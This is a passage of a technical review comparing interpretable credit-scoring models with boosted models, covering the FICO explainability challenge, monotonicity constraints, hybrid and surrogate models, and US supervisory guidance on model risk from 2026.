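A score using four characteristics matched the full regression and slightly beat XGBoost. But all the models used inputs simplified to suit a points score. Age and the number of accounts became yes-or-no answers, and three counts of late payments became a single yes or no, so XGBoost couldn't distinguish one payment 30 days late from five payments 90 days late. If XGBoost ran with the fixed settings of the paper's other experiments, it was also untuned. The result shows that a short score can capture nearly all the predictive information in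 coarse data, but this comparison didn't test boosting on the original columns.

### The FICO challenge

The most cited evidence for Rudin's position comes from the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a competition FICO launched in 2018. The competition used the home equity data from the earlier examples, which covers applicants for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 and has 23 features from each applicant's credit record. About half of the applicants had been at least 90 days overdue within 24 months.

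Accounts of what FICO asked entrants to do in its challenge differ. Rudin says they were told to build a black box and explain it afterwards. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, a summary on We Count, says one team "did not follow the rules" and submitted a fully interpretable model. According to FICO's announcement of the results, the challenge was to create models that were both accurate and explainable. The winners came from IBM, Duke and New York University.

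IBM's first-place entry was also a readable model. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on IBM's software, describes it as two rules with three conditions each. It was right about 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best models. The judging favored short rules, because the judges gave data scientists who knew the field the explanations without the predictions, then measured how well and how quickly they could work out what the model had predicted.

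These rules would be much less useful to a lender because they sort applicants into two groups without ranking the people in each. When the Duke team tested the same rule-learning method, its accuracy was 71% but its AUC was only 0.62.

#### The Duke model

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the Duke team's model, which won a separate recognition award. Rudin is one of the authors. They sorted the 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, such as missed payments or the age of the accounts. Each subscale is a small scorecard with its own estimate of the risk of default, and a second layer combines the ten estimates:

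rₖ = σ (bₖ + points for the features in subscale k)

r = σ (b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, and no α can be negative, so a higher risk on any subscale can't lower the total.

The model adds points in steps as the external risk estimate, a summary score supplied with the data, gets lower. Every applicant with a recorded estimate starts at −1.094. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768, one below 76 a further 0.595, one below 71 another 0.748 and one below 64 another 0.782. An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799. Because no step can be negative, a lower estimate can never reduce the predicted risk.

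To explain a refusal, the team takes the two subscales that contribute most and the two largest items in each. One applicant in their demonstration had a predicted risk of 95.2%. Two of the four reasons were that the average age of the accounts was 48 months or less and that it was 69 months or less. The second reason follows from the first and adds no information, so a readable model still needs someone to turn its output into sensible reasons.

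Chen and colleagues compared AUCs by ten-fold cross-validation. They tested the standard methods twice, once with the features divided into ranges and once with the original numbers:

| Model | With ranges | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | – |
| Single-layer additive model | 0.805 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.800 | 0.750 |
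| Random forest | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The Duke model's lead of 0.006 over XGBoost is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.025 between test folds. The ranges mattered more than the choice of algorithm. XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.011 without them but only matched it with them. The Polish credit bureau study found a similar effect from replacing raw numbers with WoE values, though boosting stayed ahead there.

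XGBoost can set its own cut-points, so it shouldn't need ranges chosen in advance. It improved by 0.018 with them, which suggests it had overfitted the original numbers. But Bücker and colleagues also found that a readable model did best on this data. It was the logistic regression with smooth curves, which is a GAM.

#### How far the result carries

Rudin concludes that interpretable models lost no accuracy on the FICO data. Her team's original paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), explains that each of the 23 features was meaningful on its own, and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. This limits the result, because someone had already turned the raw credit records into good features.

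The external risk estimate is the clearest example. It combines several markers of risk into one number, and the data don't show how. Readers of the Duke model can see how it uses that number, but not how the number was calculated. If the estimate already captures the important interactions, a simple model can benefit from them without having to learn them itself. Similarly, the cash-flow study found that a better algorithm added little once a commercial score was among the inputs.

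### The measured gap

The newer results, together with some from earlier sections, suggest that the size of the gap depends on the data:

| Study | Readable model and its AUC | Boosted model and its AUC | Boosting's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and Birbil, 2026 | Integer score with 4 characteristics, 0.841 | XGBoost, 0.839 | −0.002 |
| Brunholm and colleagues, 2026 | Regression on daily balances, 0.890 | XGBoost on monthly averages, 0.885 | −0.005 |
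| Zhao and Cochran, 2025 | Logistic regression, 0.865 | XGBoost, 0.883 | 0.018 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Two-layer additive model, 0.806 | XGBoost with ranges, 0.800 | −0.006 |
| Biecek and colleagues, 2021 | Logistic regression on WoE values, 0.82 | Gradient boosting, 0.835 | 0.015 |

The readable model matched or beat boosting in three studies, but in each the data contained few kinds of information or the inputs were prepared for the simpler model. Boosting led by 0.015 to 0.018 on the two large credit bureau datasets, which have many more variables and therefore more interactions to find.

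Neither of those two baselines was an EBM, which could close some of the gap with curves and pairwise terms. None of the studies in the table measures how much of the gap an EBM would close on a full credit file, though that comparison would settle most of this dispute.

The Nykredit result also fits Rudin's point that better data preparation can matter more than the algorithm, since the regression moved ahead only after the researchers improved its inputs.

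### When a readable model is hard to read

A model can be completely open and still be too long for anyone to follow. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) start with a loan-default model consisting of a single equation that multiplies together 42 features, each raised to a power. They then simplify the equation in stages and test each version as a model in its own right.

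The accuracy measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random ranking scores about the default rate, here 0.10. The full equation scored 0.886, and a version cut to six or seven features scored 0.885. Keeping only the direction of each effect, which turns the model into a sentence such as "predict default when total payment is low", lowered the score to 0.642. Turning the features into a points card lowered it to 0.329.

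The last figure can't be used to judge scorecards, because the model split each feature only once, at its median, while a scorecard builder would use several ranges and choose them from the data. On a second dataset, of 30,000 borrowers, the same step lowered the figure much less, from 0.377 to 0.303. The loan data also include payments made after the loan began, so a lender couldn't use this model on new applicants.

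The shorter version is easier to check, though. One of its seven conditions is that a high income raises the risk of default. A credit officer would question that immediately, but would be much less likely to notice it among 42 exponents.

Lumadjeng and colleagues also asked 36 people which version they would use. The 14 with a background in finance or risk chose the sentence in 57% of cases and a points-based version in 29%. The 20 AI researchers preferred points (72%). The sample is small and nobody made real decisions, but a lender shouldn't assume that its staff find a table of points the clearest format.

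An EBM with many features has the same length problem. One built on the 652 features of the XGBoost model in the FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation would have 652 curves and 212,226 possible feature pairs. A reviewer could inspect any single curve but couldn't keep the whole model in mind. Rudin, citing research on memory, says people can handle only about seven items at once.

Correlated features can also make individual curves misleading. Suppose two nearly identical counts of missed payments together add 0.8 to an applicant's log-odds of default. The model makes the same prediction whether the two curves add 0.4 each or 1.2 and −0.4, but in the second case a reviewer would see missed payments apparently reducing risk. An EBM tends towards the equal split because its training cycles through the features in small steps. The equal split avoids the wrong sign but makes each count look half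 as important as missed payments really are. SHAP produces the same distortion.

The remedy is to remove or combine overlapping features before training. Scorecard builders already do this, and it is part of the extra work that Rudin says readable models require.

### The vendors' case

Companies that sell machine learning models to lenders reject much of this argument. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) says that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". It argues that less accurate models lead to more loans that borrowers can't repay or fewer loans to people who could repay them.

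The white paper doesn't support this with a measured comparison between Zest AI's models and an EBM or a carefully built additive model. It says that switching to machine learning has in many cases raised lenders' approval rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without adding risk, but that figure doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a readable model.

Zest AI is more persuasive when it questions how readable the alternatives are. Even a simple underwriting model can have a few dozen features, many of them ratios, and a feature with a large weight does little to separate applicants' scores if it hardly varies between them. Lenders also use computers to produce reasons from simple models. As the scorecard example in the previous section showed, the main reason can depend on the comparison group even when every point is visible. But in a model without pairwise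 terms, a given change in one characteristic has the same effect on every applicant's log-odds, so a reviewer has much less to check.

The company also says its explanations are exact. It uses Shapley values for tree models and a related method, integrated gradients, for neural networks, and says neither replaces the model with an approximation, as LIME does. For trees, the arithmetic is exact, but a Shapley value still depends on the baseline, and a different baseline can change the main reason for a refusal. Both sides can therefore be right, because the explanation is exact for the chosen baseline but is still a summary that leaves out most of the model.

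Zest AI tested its reasons on one of its own underwriting models. For each stated reason, it replaced the applicant's values with those of approved borrowers and rescored the application. Scores improved by 15% to 53% on average, and the reason fell by 5 to 16 places in the ranking. This is good evidence that the stated features affect the score, but weaker evidence that they were the principal reasons. Approved borrowers' values would probably improve the score for many other features too, and the published results don't include any reasons the notices left out.

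Zest AI sells the models as well as the explanations, and reports more than 600 active models. It would lose business if lenders could do as well with free software. Rudin has an interest in the opposite conclusion, since she has spent much of her career developing interpretable methods. She argues that companies have little incentive to look for simple models because they can't charge for each prediction once customers can compute it themselves. A readable model can also be kept secret. Chen and colleagues point out that Equifax and Wells Fargo have both described explainable credit models that remain proprietary.

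Rudin proposes two rules that would test the vendors' claim. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. A lender could follow the milder rule voluntarily by asking its supplier to fit an EBM to the same loans and report both models' AUCs on later borrowers.

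## Making boosted models readable with constraints and simpler copies

A lender can also keep a boosted model but restrict what it learns, or use a complex model to help build a simpler one. Some of these methods produce a readable model that makes the decision, while others still use a complex model to decide and make only part of its behaviour easier to check.

### Monotonicity constraints

A lender can use a monotonicity constraint to ensure that predicted risk can move in only one direction as a given feature rises. For example, the constraint can prevent higher utilisation from lowering an applicant's predicted risk if their other features stay the same.

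XGBoost enforces this rule as it builds each tree. Suppose 40 borrowers with utilisation above 95% all happened to repay. In the first round of the earlier boosting example, a leaf containing only these borrowers would have a value of −1.11, making them look safer than people with low utilisation. With the constraint, XGBoost rejects any split on utilisation that gives the higher side a lower value, no matter how much it would improve the fit.

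Rejecting splits isn't enough, because trees also split on other features. Suppose a tree splits at 30% utilisation, which gives values of −0.68 and +0.74, and then splits both groups by the length of the credit file:

| Borrowers | Leaf value without bounds | Leaf value with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, long file | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| High utilisation, long file | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Low utilisation, short file | +0.20 | +0.03 |
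| High utilisation, short file | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Without bounds, high utilisation would slightly lower the predicted risk of people with short files, even though the split on utilisation assigned higher risk to the high-utilisation side. XGBoost prevents this by using the midpoint of −0.68 and +0.74, which is 0.03, as the upper limit for every leaf on the low-utilisation side and the lower limit for every leaf on the high-utilisation side. Every tree then satisfies the constraint, and so does their sum.

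The bound is stricter than the rule requires. A value of 0.10 for low utilisation and a short file would also have satisfied the rule and fitted the data better. This is one way a constraint can reduce accuracy even when its direction is right.

Koklev notes that LightGBM, another boosting library, also restricts splits and bounds leaf values. CatBoost instead adjusts the leaf values in each round to keep the whole model monotone.

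A reviewer gets a guarantee that covers every combination of features, so they don't have to search for dips in risk that affect only a few kinds of applicant.

The constraint also helps with refusals. If a lender compares an applicant with someone who has lower utilisation, SHAP values can't show that the applicant's higher utilisation reduced the risk. If the lender advises an applicant to get below 40% utilisation, paying off the whole balance can't make the score worse, unless it also changes a feature the lender left unconstrained.

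#### What the constraints cost

Koklev measured the loss of accuracy on five public datasets with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each dataset and library, the study compares a constrained model with an unconstrained one. Both used the same borrowers and features, and both were free to choose from the same 625 combinations of settings (256 for the largest dataset). The "price of monotonicity" is the relative loss of AUC:

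price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) ÷ AUC without constraints

Koklev chose the direction of each constraint from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and did not constrain features whose effect was unclear. The table gives the range across the three libraries. Negative numbers mean the constraints improved the model.

| Dataset | Borrowers | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
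|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |

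On the two largest datasets, the loss was at most 0.2%. From an AUC of 0.80, a 0.2% loss is a fall of 0.0016, about a tenth of the 0.015 lead that gradient boosting had over a weight of evidence (WoE) regression in the Polish credit bureau study. The Lending Club result is particularly useful because Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, while the other four tests used random splits.

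The loss is larger on the Taiwanese data, where AUC falls by roughly 0.009 from 0.78. But Kanziga and colleagues found that unconstrained XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.056 on the same data, so boosting would keep most of its advantage.

The constraints reduced accuracy by far the most on the Polish company data. Koklev suggests that constraining 41 financial ratios left the model too little flexibility for the amount of data. The Brier score worsened much more than the AUC, which measures only ranking, so a lender that checked only the AUC would have missed most of the damage. The size of the loss is uncertain because the test set contained only about 150 bankruptcies, and the 95% interval for XGBoost's loss runs from 0.1% to 4.4%.

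Koklev concludes that constraints cause almost no loss of accuracy on large datasets. However, the two largest datasets also have the fewest features, so the study can't fully separate the effect of size from that of having few constraints. The tests don't cover a lender with millions of borrowers and constraints on several hundred credit bureau features.

#### Constraints in the wrong direction

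Koklev also reversed every constraint, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk. XGBoost then lost 8.6% of its AUC on average, compared with 0.9% under the correct constraints. On Give Me Some Credit, the loss rose from 0.2% to 21.2%, and on Lending Club it reached 9.7%. These losses show that the constrained features matter to the predictions and that the model can't easily compensate for a wrong constraint.

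A coding mistake can easily set a constraint in the wrong direction, for example when a developer assumes that higher numbers in a column mean riskier borrowers but they actually mean safer ones. The results suggest that such a mistake in an important feature would usually show up as a sharp fall in accuracy. However, Koklev reversed all the constraints together, so a single reversed constraint among 40 could be harder to notice.

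On the Polish company data, the reversed constraints reduced predictive performance only 1.6 times as much as the supposedly correct ones. Koklev suggests reconsidering constraints whenever they reduce performance almost as much as wrong ones do. By that standard, some of the 41 directions may not have suited the data, and the loss of up to 2.9% may overstate the loss from well-chosen constraints.

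#### What stays hidden

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. The four-group example already satisfies the constraint, but a reviewer who knows only that can't tell that high utilisation raises the probability of default (PD) much more for people with long files than for people with short ones.

The lender therefore still needs SHAP or a similar method to give reasons, and the choice of baseline can still change the main reason. Constraints don't apply to categories with no natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, and they remove real dips in risk as well as accidental ones.

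The boosted model still makes the decision. The constraint reliably describes that model, but it covers only one aspect of its behaviour. Additive models and neural networks can also be made monotone, but Koklev tested only boosted trees, so constraining the other two could reduce accuracy by a different amount.

### Turning trees into a regression

Another way to use trees is to extract a few simple rules from them and use these as predictors in a logistic regression. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, call their version penalised logistic tree regression.

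The method first fits a one-split tree to each feature and turns the split into a yes-or-no variable, such as "utilisation above 30%". It then fits a two-split tree to each pair of features and adds a variable that is true only when one feature is below its threshold and the other is above its threshold, such as "utilisation below 30% and a file longer than five years".

The last step is a logistic regression on the original features and all of these rules. Fifteen features produce 15 single rules and 105 paired ones, so the regression has 135 inputs. A penalty removes most of them:

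minimise average logistic loss + λ × Σ wₖ |θₖ|

Here θₖ is the coefficient of input k, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The weight wₖ is larger for inputs that looked weak in a preliminary estimate, so the regression tends to drop those inputs and leave the strong ones nearly unchanged. Statisticians call this the adaptive lasso.

In the four-group example, and ignoring the small effect of the penalty, the regression could look like this:

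| Term | Log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 |
| High utilisation | +0.20 |
| Long file | −0.20 |
| Low utilisation and long file | −1.49 |

All four groups get the correct probability of default (PD). People with low utilisation and a long file get log-odds of −3.89, which is a PD of 2%. Those with high utilisation and a short file get −2.00, or 12%, and the other two groups get −2.20, or 10%.

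The reader sees something close to a scorecard with an extra row for the combination, and the model computes the decision from those rows. The method automatically searches all pairs of features but not interactions among three or more, which a boosted model can find.

The more rules survive, the harder the result is to read. With 87 features there are 3,741 pairs, and utilisation could appear in dozens of rules as well as in its original form. To see how utilisation affects one applicant, a reader would have to add up every row that mentions it. In the small table above, for example, a person with a long file who moves to high utilisation gains the 0.20 term and loses the −1.49 term.

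In simulations and on four real credit default datasets, Dumitrescu and colleagues found that the method predicted default significantly better than logistic regression and was competitive with a random forest. On Lending Club loans, however, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* found it less accurate than both XGBoost and an explainable boosting machine (EBM).

A likely weakness of rules is that each one treats everyone on the same side of a threshold alike, so it takes many rules to describe risk that rises smoothly. De Lange, Bogaert and colleagues address this in *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* with spline-rule ensembles, which add smooth curves (splines) and straight-line terms to rules taken from a collection of trees.

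De Lange and colleagues report that spline-rule ensembles outperform other interpretable models, including those that use only rules, and compete well with the most accurate models. They did particularly well on datasets with a high proportion of numeric features, which is encouraging for lenders, whose data are mostly balances, counts and account ages. But the reader has to combine curves, lines and rules to follow a single score, which is harder than adding up points.

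### Using a boosted model to choose the features

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* uses a black-box model only to choose the features for a readable model. The researchers trained XGBoost on 87 features of Lending Club loans and ranked the features by their SHAP values. They then fitted readable models to different numbers of the highest-ranked features. They trained on loans made up to July 2015 and tested on loans made from then until the end of 2018.

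| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87 | 0.665 |
| XGBoost | 87 | 0.669 |
| EBM | 87 | 0.674 |
| XGBoost | Top 20 | 0.664 |
| EBM | Top 20 | 0.672 |

Accuracy stopped improving noticeably after about ten features, 88.5% fewer than the full set. The EBM did at least as well as XGBoost throughout. The ten-feature version has ten curves to check, and those curves determine the decision. The lender uses SHAP only to choose the features, so a mistake in the SHAP ranking might make the model less accurate but couldn't put a false reason in a refusal letter.

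Overlapping features can distort a SHAP ranking, so the researchers looked for strongly correlated pairs among the top 25 features and dropped the lower-ranked feature of each pair until 20 features were left, always keeping the top ten. Removing these features raised the AUC by only 0.0017 for XGBoost and 0.0005 for the EBM.

Leaving out pairwise terms also reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding nine of them improved no accuracy measure by more than 0.4%. One of the terms implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Removing it eliminated a pattern that the lender would have struggled to defend, and the separate curves for income and loan size both made financial sense.

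The study is weaker evidence that simplifying a model generally preserves its accuracy. XGBoost led logistic regression by only 0.003 on these loans, so the smaller model had little extra accuracy to lose. Boosting's lead was much bigger on the large credit bureau datasets discussed earlier. The researchers also say they didn't tune their starting models extensively.

The lender may not have needed the black box to find these features, because logistic regression, XGBoost and the EBM all rank the FICO score, loan amount, income and debt-to-income ratio among their top five. A ranking from XGBoost would probably be more useful on a wide credit file with many weak features and interactions.

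All the models in the study gave extra weight to defaulters, which helps a model recognise them but normally makes its PDs too high. A lender would have to recalibrate the final model before using it to set interest rates.

### A scorecard with a boosted correction

To build the hybrid model mentioned earlier, Kanziga and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict a scorecard's errors, meaning the actual outcome (1 or 0) minus the scorecard's probability, p. The hybrid then adds part of the predicted error to p:

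hybrid probability = p + α × predicted error

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) × [4p (1 − p)]^γ

The expression in square brackets equals 1 when p is 50% and approaches zero as p nears 0% or 100%. The correction therefore counts most when the scorecard's prediction is least certain. The researchers chose α_min, α_max and γ by cross-validation, and the best values on their East African data were 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

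Suppose the scorecard gives an applicant a PD of 10% and XGBoost predicts that this is eight percentage points too low. The bracket is 0.36, which makes α about 0.42. The correction is then 3.3 points, and the hybrid PD is 13.3%.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards, default | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| East Africa, owning a bank account | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
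| Thin-file group in East Africa, owning a bank account | 0.782 | 0.856 | 0.840 |

The hybrid matched XGBoost's AUC on the Taiwanese data and came within 0.004 of it in East Africa, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, but mostly because of a final recalibration step. In East Africa, the same step lowered the scorecard's Brier score from 0.158 to 0.088, almost as good as the hybrid's 0.085.

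The correction seemed to help thin-file people most, raising the AUC by 0.058 compared with 0.015 for everyone. Kanziga and colleagues defined this group by education, access to a mobile phone and formal employment. Only about 37 of the 1,559 people in it (2.4%) had a bank account, so the estimates are imprecise. The result also concerns account ownership rather than default.

The researchers had expected the model to rely more on XGBoost for people with thin credit files, but it relied on XGBoost slightly less for them. The scorecard gave most of them a high probability of having no account, which kept α small.

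#### How much of the decision is readable

The hybrid loses almost no accuracy compared with XGBoost, but it isn't very transparent. For 65% of borrowers in the Taiwanese data, the correction made up more than 30% of the combined size of the two parts. It made up 10% or less for only 6%. The correction is a boosted model, so the lender needs SHAP to explain it.

These shares also depend on the arbitrary choice of whether the model predicts default or repayment. The applicant with a scorecard PD of 10% has a correction of 3.3 points, which is 25% of the combined size. If the model predicted repayment, that share would fall to about 4% without any change in the decision. Someone with a scorecard PD of 60% and the same predicted error has a correction nearly twice as large, at 6.2 points, but its share is only 9%, so the prediction counts as fully interpretable under this measure.

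Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which matter for one of the study's more attractive findings. The riskiest borrowers mostly fall in the readable group (69.5% of that group defaulted in the Taiwanese data), but much of this pattern follows from the formula.

If the lender refuses anyone with a PD above 12%, the applicant in the example would have passed on the scorecard alone, and the correction led to the refusal. A notice that listed only the scorecard's reasons would omit the correction, which changed the outcome.

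### Sending a few borrowers to a complex model

A lender can use a simple model for most applicants and a complex one for the rest. Chen, Ye and Ye (2022), in *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk*, trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the same borrowers. They then trained another network to recognise cases where the two models disagreed about default and the neural network was right. The lender would use the neural network for the applicants this second network flags and the regression for everyone else.

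| | Taiwanese credit cards | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, logistic regression | 0.711 | 0.694 |
| AUC, neural network | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| Share of borrowers sent to the network | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Wrong predictions in that group, logistic regression | 63.8% | 59.4% |
| Wrong predictions in that group, neural network | 34.5% | 40.4% |

These small groups account for nearly all of the network's advantage in yes-or-no predictions. On the Taiwanese data, the regression alone is wrong for 18.2% of borrowers and the network alone for 17.7%. Switching models for 2.3% of borrowers would lower the error rate to about 17.5%. On Give Me Some Credit, switching would lower the error rate from 7.1% to 6.8%, the same as for the network alone.

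But these predictions use a PD cut-off of 50%, and few lenders would set theirs that high. A lender with a cut-off of 10% might need to send a different and much larger group to the network. The study also gives no AUC for the combined system, so it doesn't show whether the system ranks borrowers as well as the network does.

For roughly 98% of applicants, the regression's coefficients determine the decision. The network handles the rest, almost all of whom it predicts will default when the regression predicts they won't. These applicants are the most likely to need an explanation, but their decisions come from the less readable model. A second, very small neural network selects which model to use for each applicant.

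#### What the routing reveals

The routing is probably more useful for finding faults in the simple model. In the Taiwanese data, 92.7% of the borrowers sent to the network were exactly two months behind in the most recent month. When Chen, Ye and Ye changed borrowers' status from two months behind to one, the network's predicted risk fell by an average of 64.5 percentage points. The regression had underestimated the risk because it assigned the same change in log-odds to every step on the repayment scale.

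In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important features for the routing were three counts of late payments. The first late payment raises the risk sharply, while a fifth adds little. Unlike a plain regression, a scorecard can capture that pattern.

A good scorecard builder would therefore have fixed much of this without a neural network. In the study by Chi and Birbil described earlier, a logistic regression that recorded late payments only as yes or no reached an AUC of 0.84 on Give Me Some Credit. That is higher than the neural network's 0.816 here, although the two studies didn't use exactly the same borrowers. A lender that finds such a group can add a row to its scorecard and may then not need the second model.

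### Replacing a black box with a copy

A lender can also train a readable model to imitate a complex one. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018), in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, tried this on mortgages from BBVA, a Spanish bank. They generated a million artificial applicants by drawing random values across each feature's range. They then recorded the original model's yes-or-no prediction for each applicant and trained a decision tree to reproduce those predictions.

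Real loans are limited in number and their outcomes are noisy. But a lender can train the copy on as many artificial applicants as it likes, and the original model always gives the same applicant the same score. With enough artificial applicants, a sufficiently flexible copy could in theory match the original almost perfectly.

Unceta and colleagues intended the copy to replace the original, so that the tree would make the decisions and a reader could follow an applicant's path through it. They copied a boosted model and a logistic regression. The regression's inputs were variables that experts had built from the raw data. Because these variables were hard to interpret, the purpose of copying the regression was to recover a model that uses the original features.

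| Model | Correct predictions on real loans |
|---|---|
| Boosted model | 79% |
| Tree copied from the boosted model | 74% |
| Logistic regression on constructed variables | 77% |
| Tree copied from that regression | 71% |
| Logistic regression on the original features | 72% |

The copies were five or six percentage points less accurate than the boosted model. The data covered 1,328 mortgages in Mexico, of which 1,025 were repaid, so predicting that everyone would repay would be right 77% of the time. Both copies did worse than that. The boosted model beat this naive rule by only two points, or about five loans in a test set of around 266, so there was little skill to copy. The study doesn't report an AUC.

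The artificial applicants may be part of the problem. Drawing each feature separately produces combinations that no real borrower would have, and the tree uses many of its branches to reproduce the original model's predictions for them. Unceta and colleagues acknowledge that covering all the combinations gets harder with more features. Their mortgage data had 19 features, and a credit bureau file can have hundreds.

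They also put no limit on the size of the tree. This helps it match the original model, but a tree trained to reproduce a million predictions can grow thousands of branches. A reader could still trace one applicant's path, but checking the whole tree would be about as hard as checking the original. A smaller tree would be easier to read but would probably match the original less closely.

Copying yes-or-no answers also throws away information. If the cut-off in the four-group example is a PD of 11%, the original model refuses only people with high utilisation and a short file. The copy would learn that rule perfectly but couldn't tell borrowers with a PD of 2% from those with a PD of 10%. A lender could instead train the copy on the original's PDs, which is called distillation. The copy could then rank borrowers and support pricing, provided the original's PDs were well calibrated.

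A lender might keep the boosted model for decisions and use the tree only to explain them. That would preserve the model's accuracy, but the tree would then be a post hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection to simplified copies would apply to it.

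## What supervisors ask for and what lenders use

A lender that has chosen one of these models still has to convince its own validators and its supervisor that the model works. US bank supervisors don't require a readable model, and in April 2026 they made their written guidance less demanding. European supervisors want banks to justify any added complexity in the models that determine their capital. Many European banks now use AI in credit scoring, but often alongside a traditional model and with a person making the decision.

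### Validating a complex score

The three US bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC) issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The FDIC gave its examiners much the same list in 2007, but each part takes more work with a complex model.

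Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, including the choice of past loans, features and assumptions. A validator can read a scorecard row by row but has to test a boosted model by checking how its outputs respond to different inputs. Where reviewing the theory behind a model isn't practical, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or a comparison with other models.

The bank's existing scorecard is an obvious comparison. In the four-group example, the regression gave the safest borrowers a probability of default (PD) of 4.2%, while a boosted model would give them 2%. For 2,500 such borrowers, the regression would predict 105 defaults and the boosted model 50, so the validator can check which prediction is closer to the actual defaults on later loans. The validator can also retrain the model with different random seeds and count how many decisions change. The guidance leaves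 the choice of tests to the bank.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 3% probability of default, so about 60 should default, but 80 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, a result this high would occur less than 1% of the time. But defaults cluster in recessions, so the validator should also check the scorecard's predictions for the same borrowers. If both models' predictions were too low by a similar amount, the economy is a more likely cause than a fault in the new model.

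Monitoring continues as long as the bank uses the model, because the bank's customers, products and markets change. All three parts depend on what the supervisors call effective challenge, or review by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough authority to get it changed. A bank that buys or builds a complex model therefore needs validators skilled enough to question it.

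### US guidance since April 2026

The new guidance, SR 26-2, came out on 17 April 2026 and replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks are generally outside its scope unless they rely heavily on complex models or do business that is unusual for a community bank.

Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new guidance also sets no interval for reviewing models, whereas the 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year.

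On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance covers models in general and has no separate section on credit scoring.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control these systems. The guidance covers other AI models, including boosted trees and ordinary neural networks.

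Some credit models are harder to classify because the guidance doesn't define "generative". Nubank trains nuFormer partly like a language model, but its final output is a probability of default, the same kind of estimate a scorecard produces, so a US bank with a similar model could probably treat it as covered.

The guidance mentions explainability directly only once, when it suggests that validators use interpretability measures. It sets no minimum standard and doesn't name any method. But it treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for closer oversight of models that affect large portfolios or important decisions. A boosted model that decides every credit card application would therefore need a more thorough review than one that only suggests features for a scorecard.

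The agencies may ask for more later. In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the problems with more advanced AI, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The agencies have also said they plan to seek public comment on how banks manage AI models.

#### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework covers uses including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises its six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

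Under the OCC's supervisory framework, explainability is one of several factors a bank could consider when it assesses a system's risk, along with the consequences of a decision and how easily the bank can reverse it. The framework creates no new obligations for banks, though it notes that an opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the rules. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC also told examiners that banks may classify a system by its consequences and degree of human oversight instead of its technical sophistication. A bank could therefore put a scorecard and a boosted model in the same risk class if they make the same decisions.

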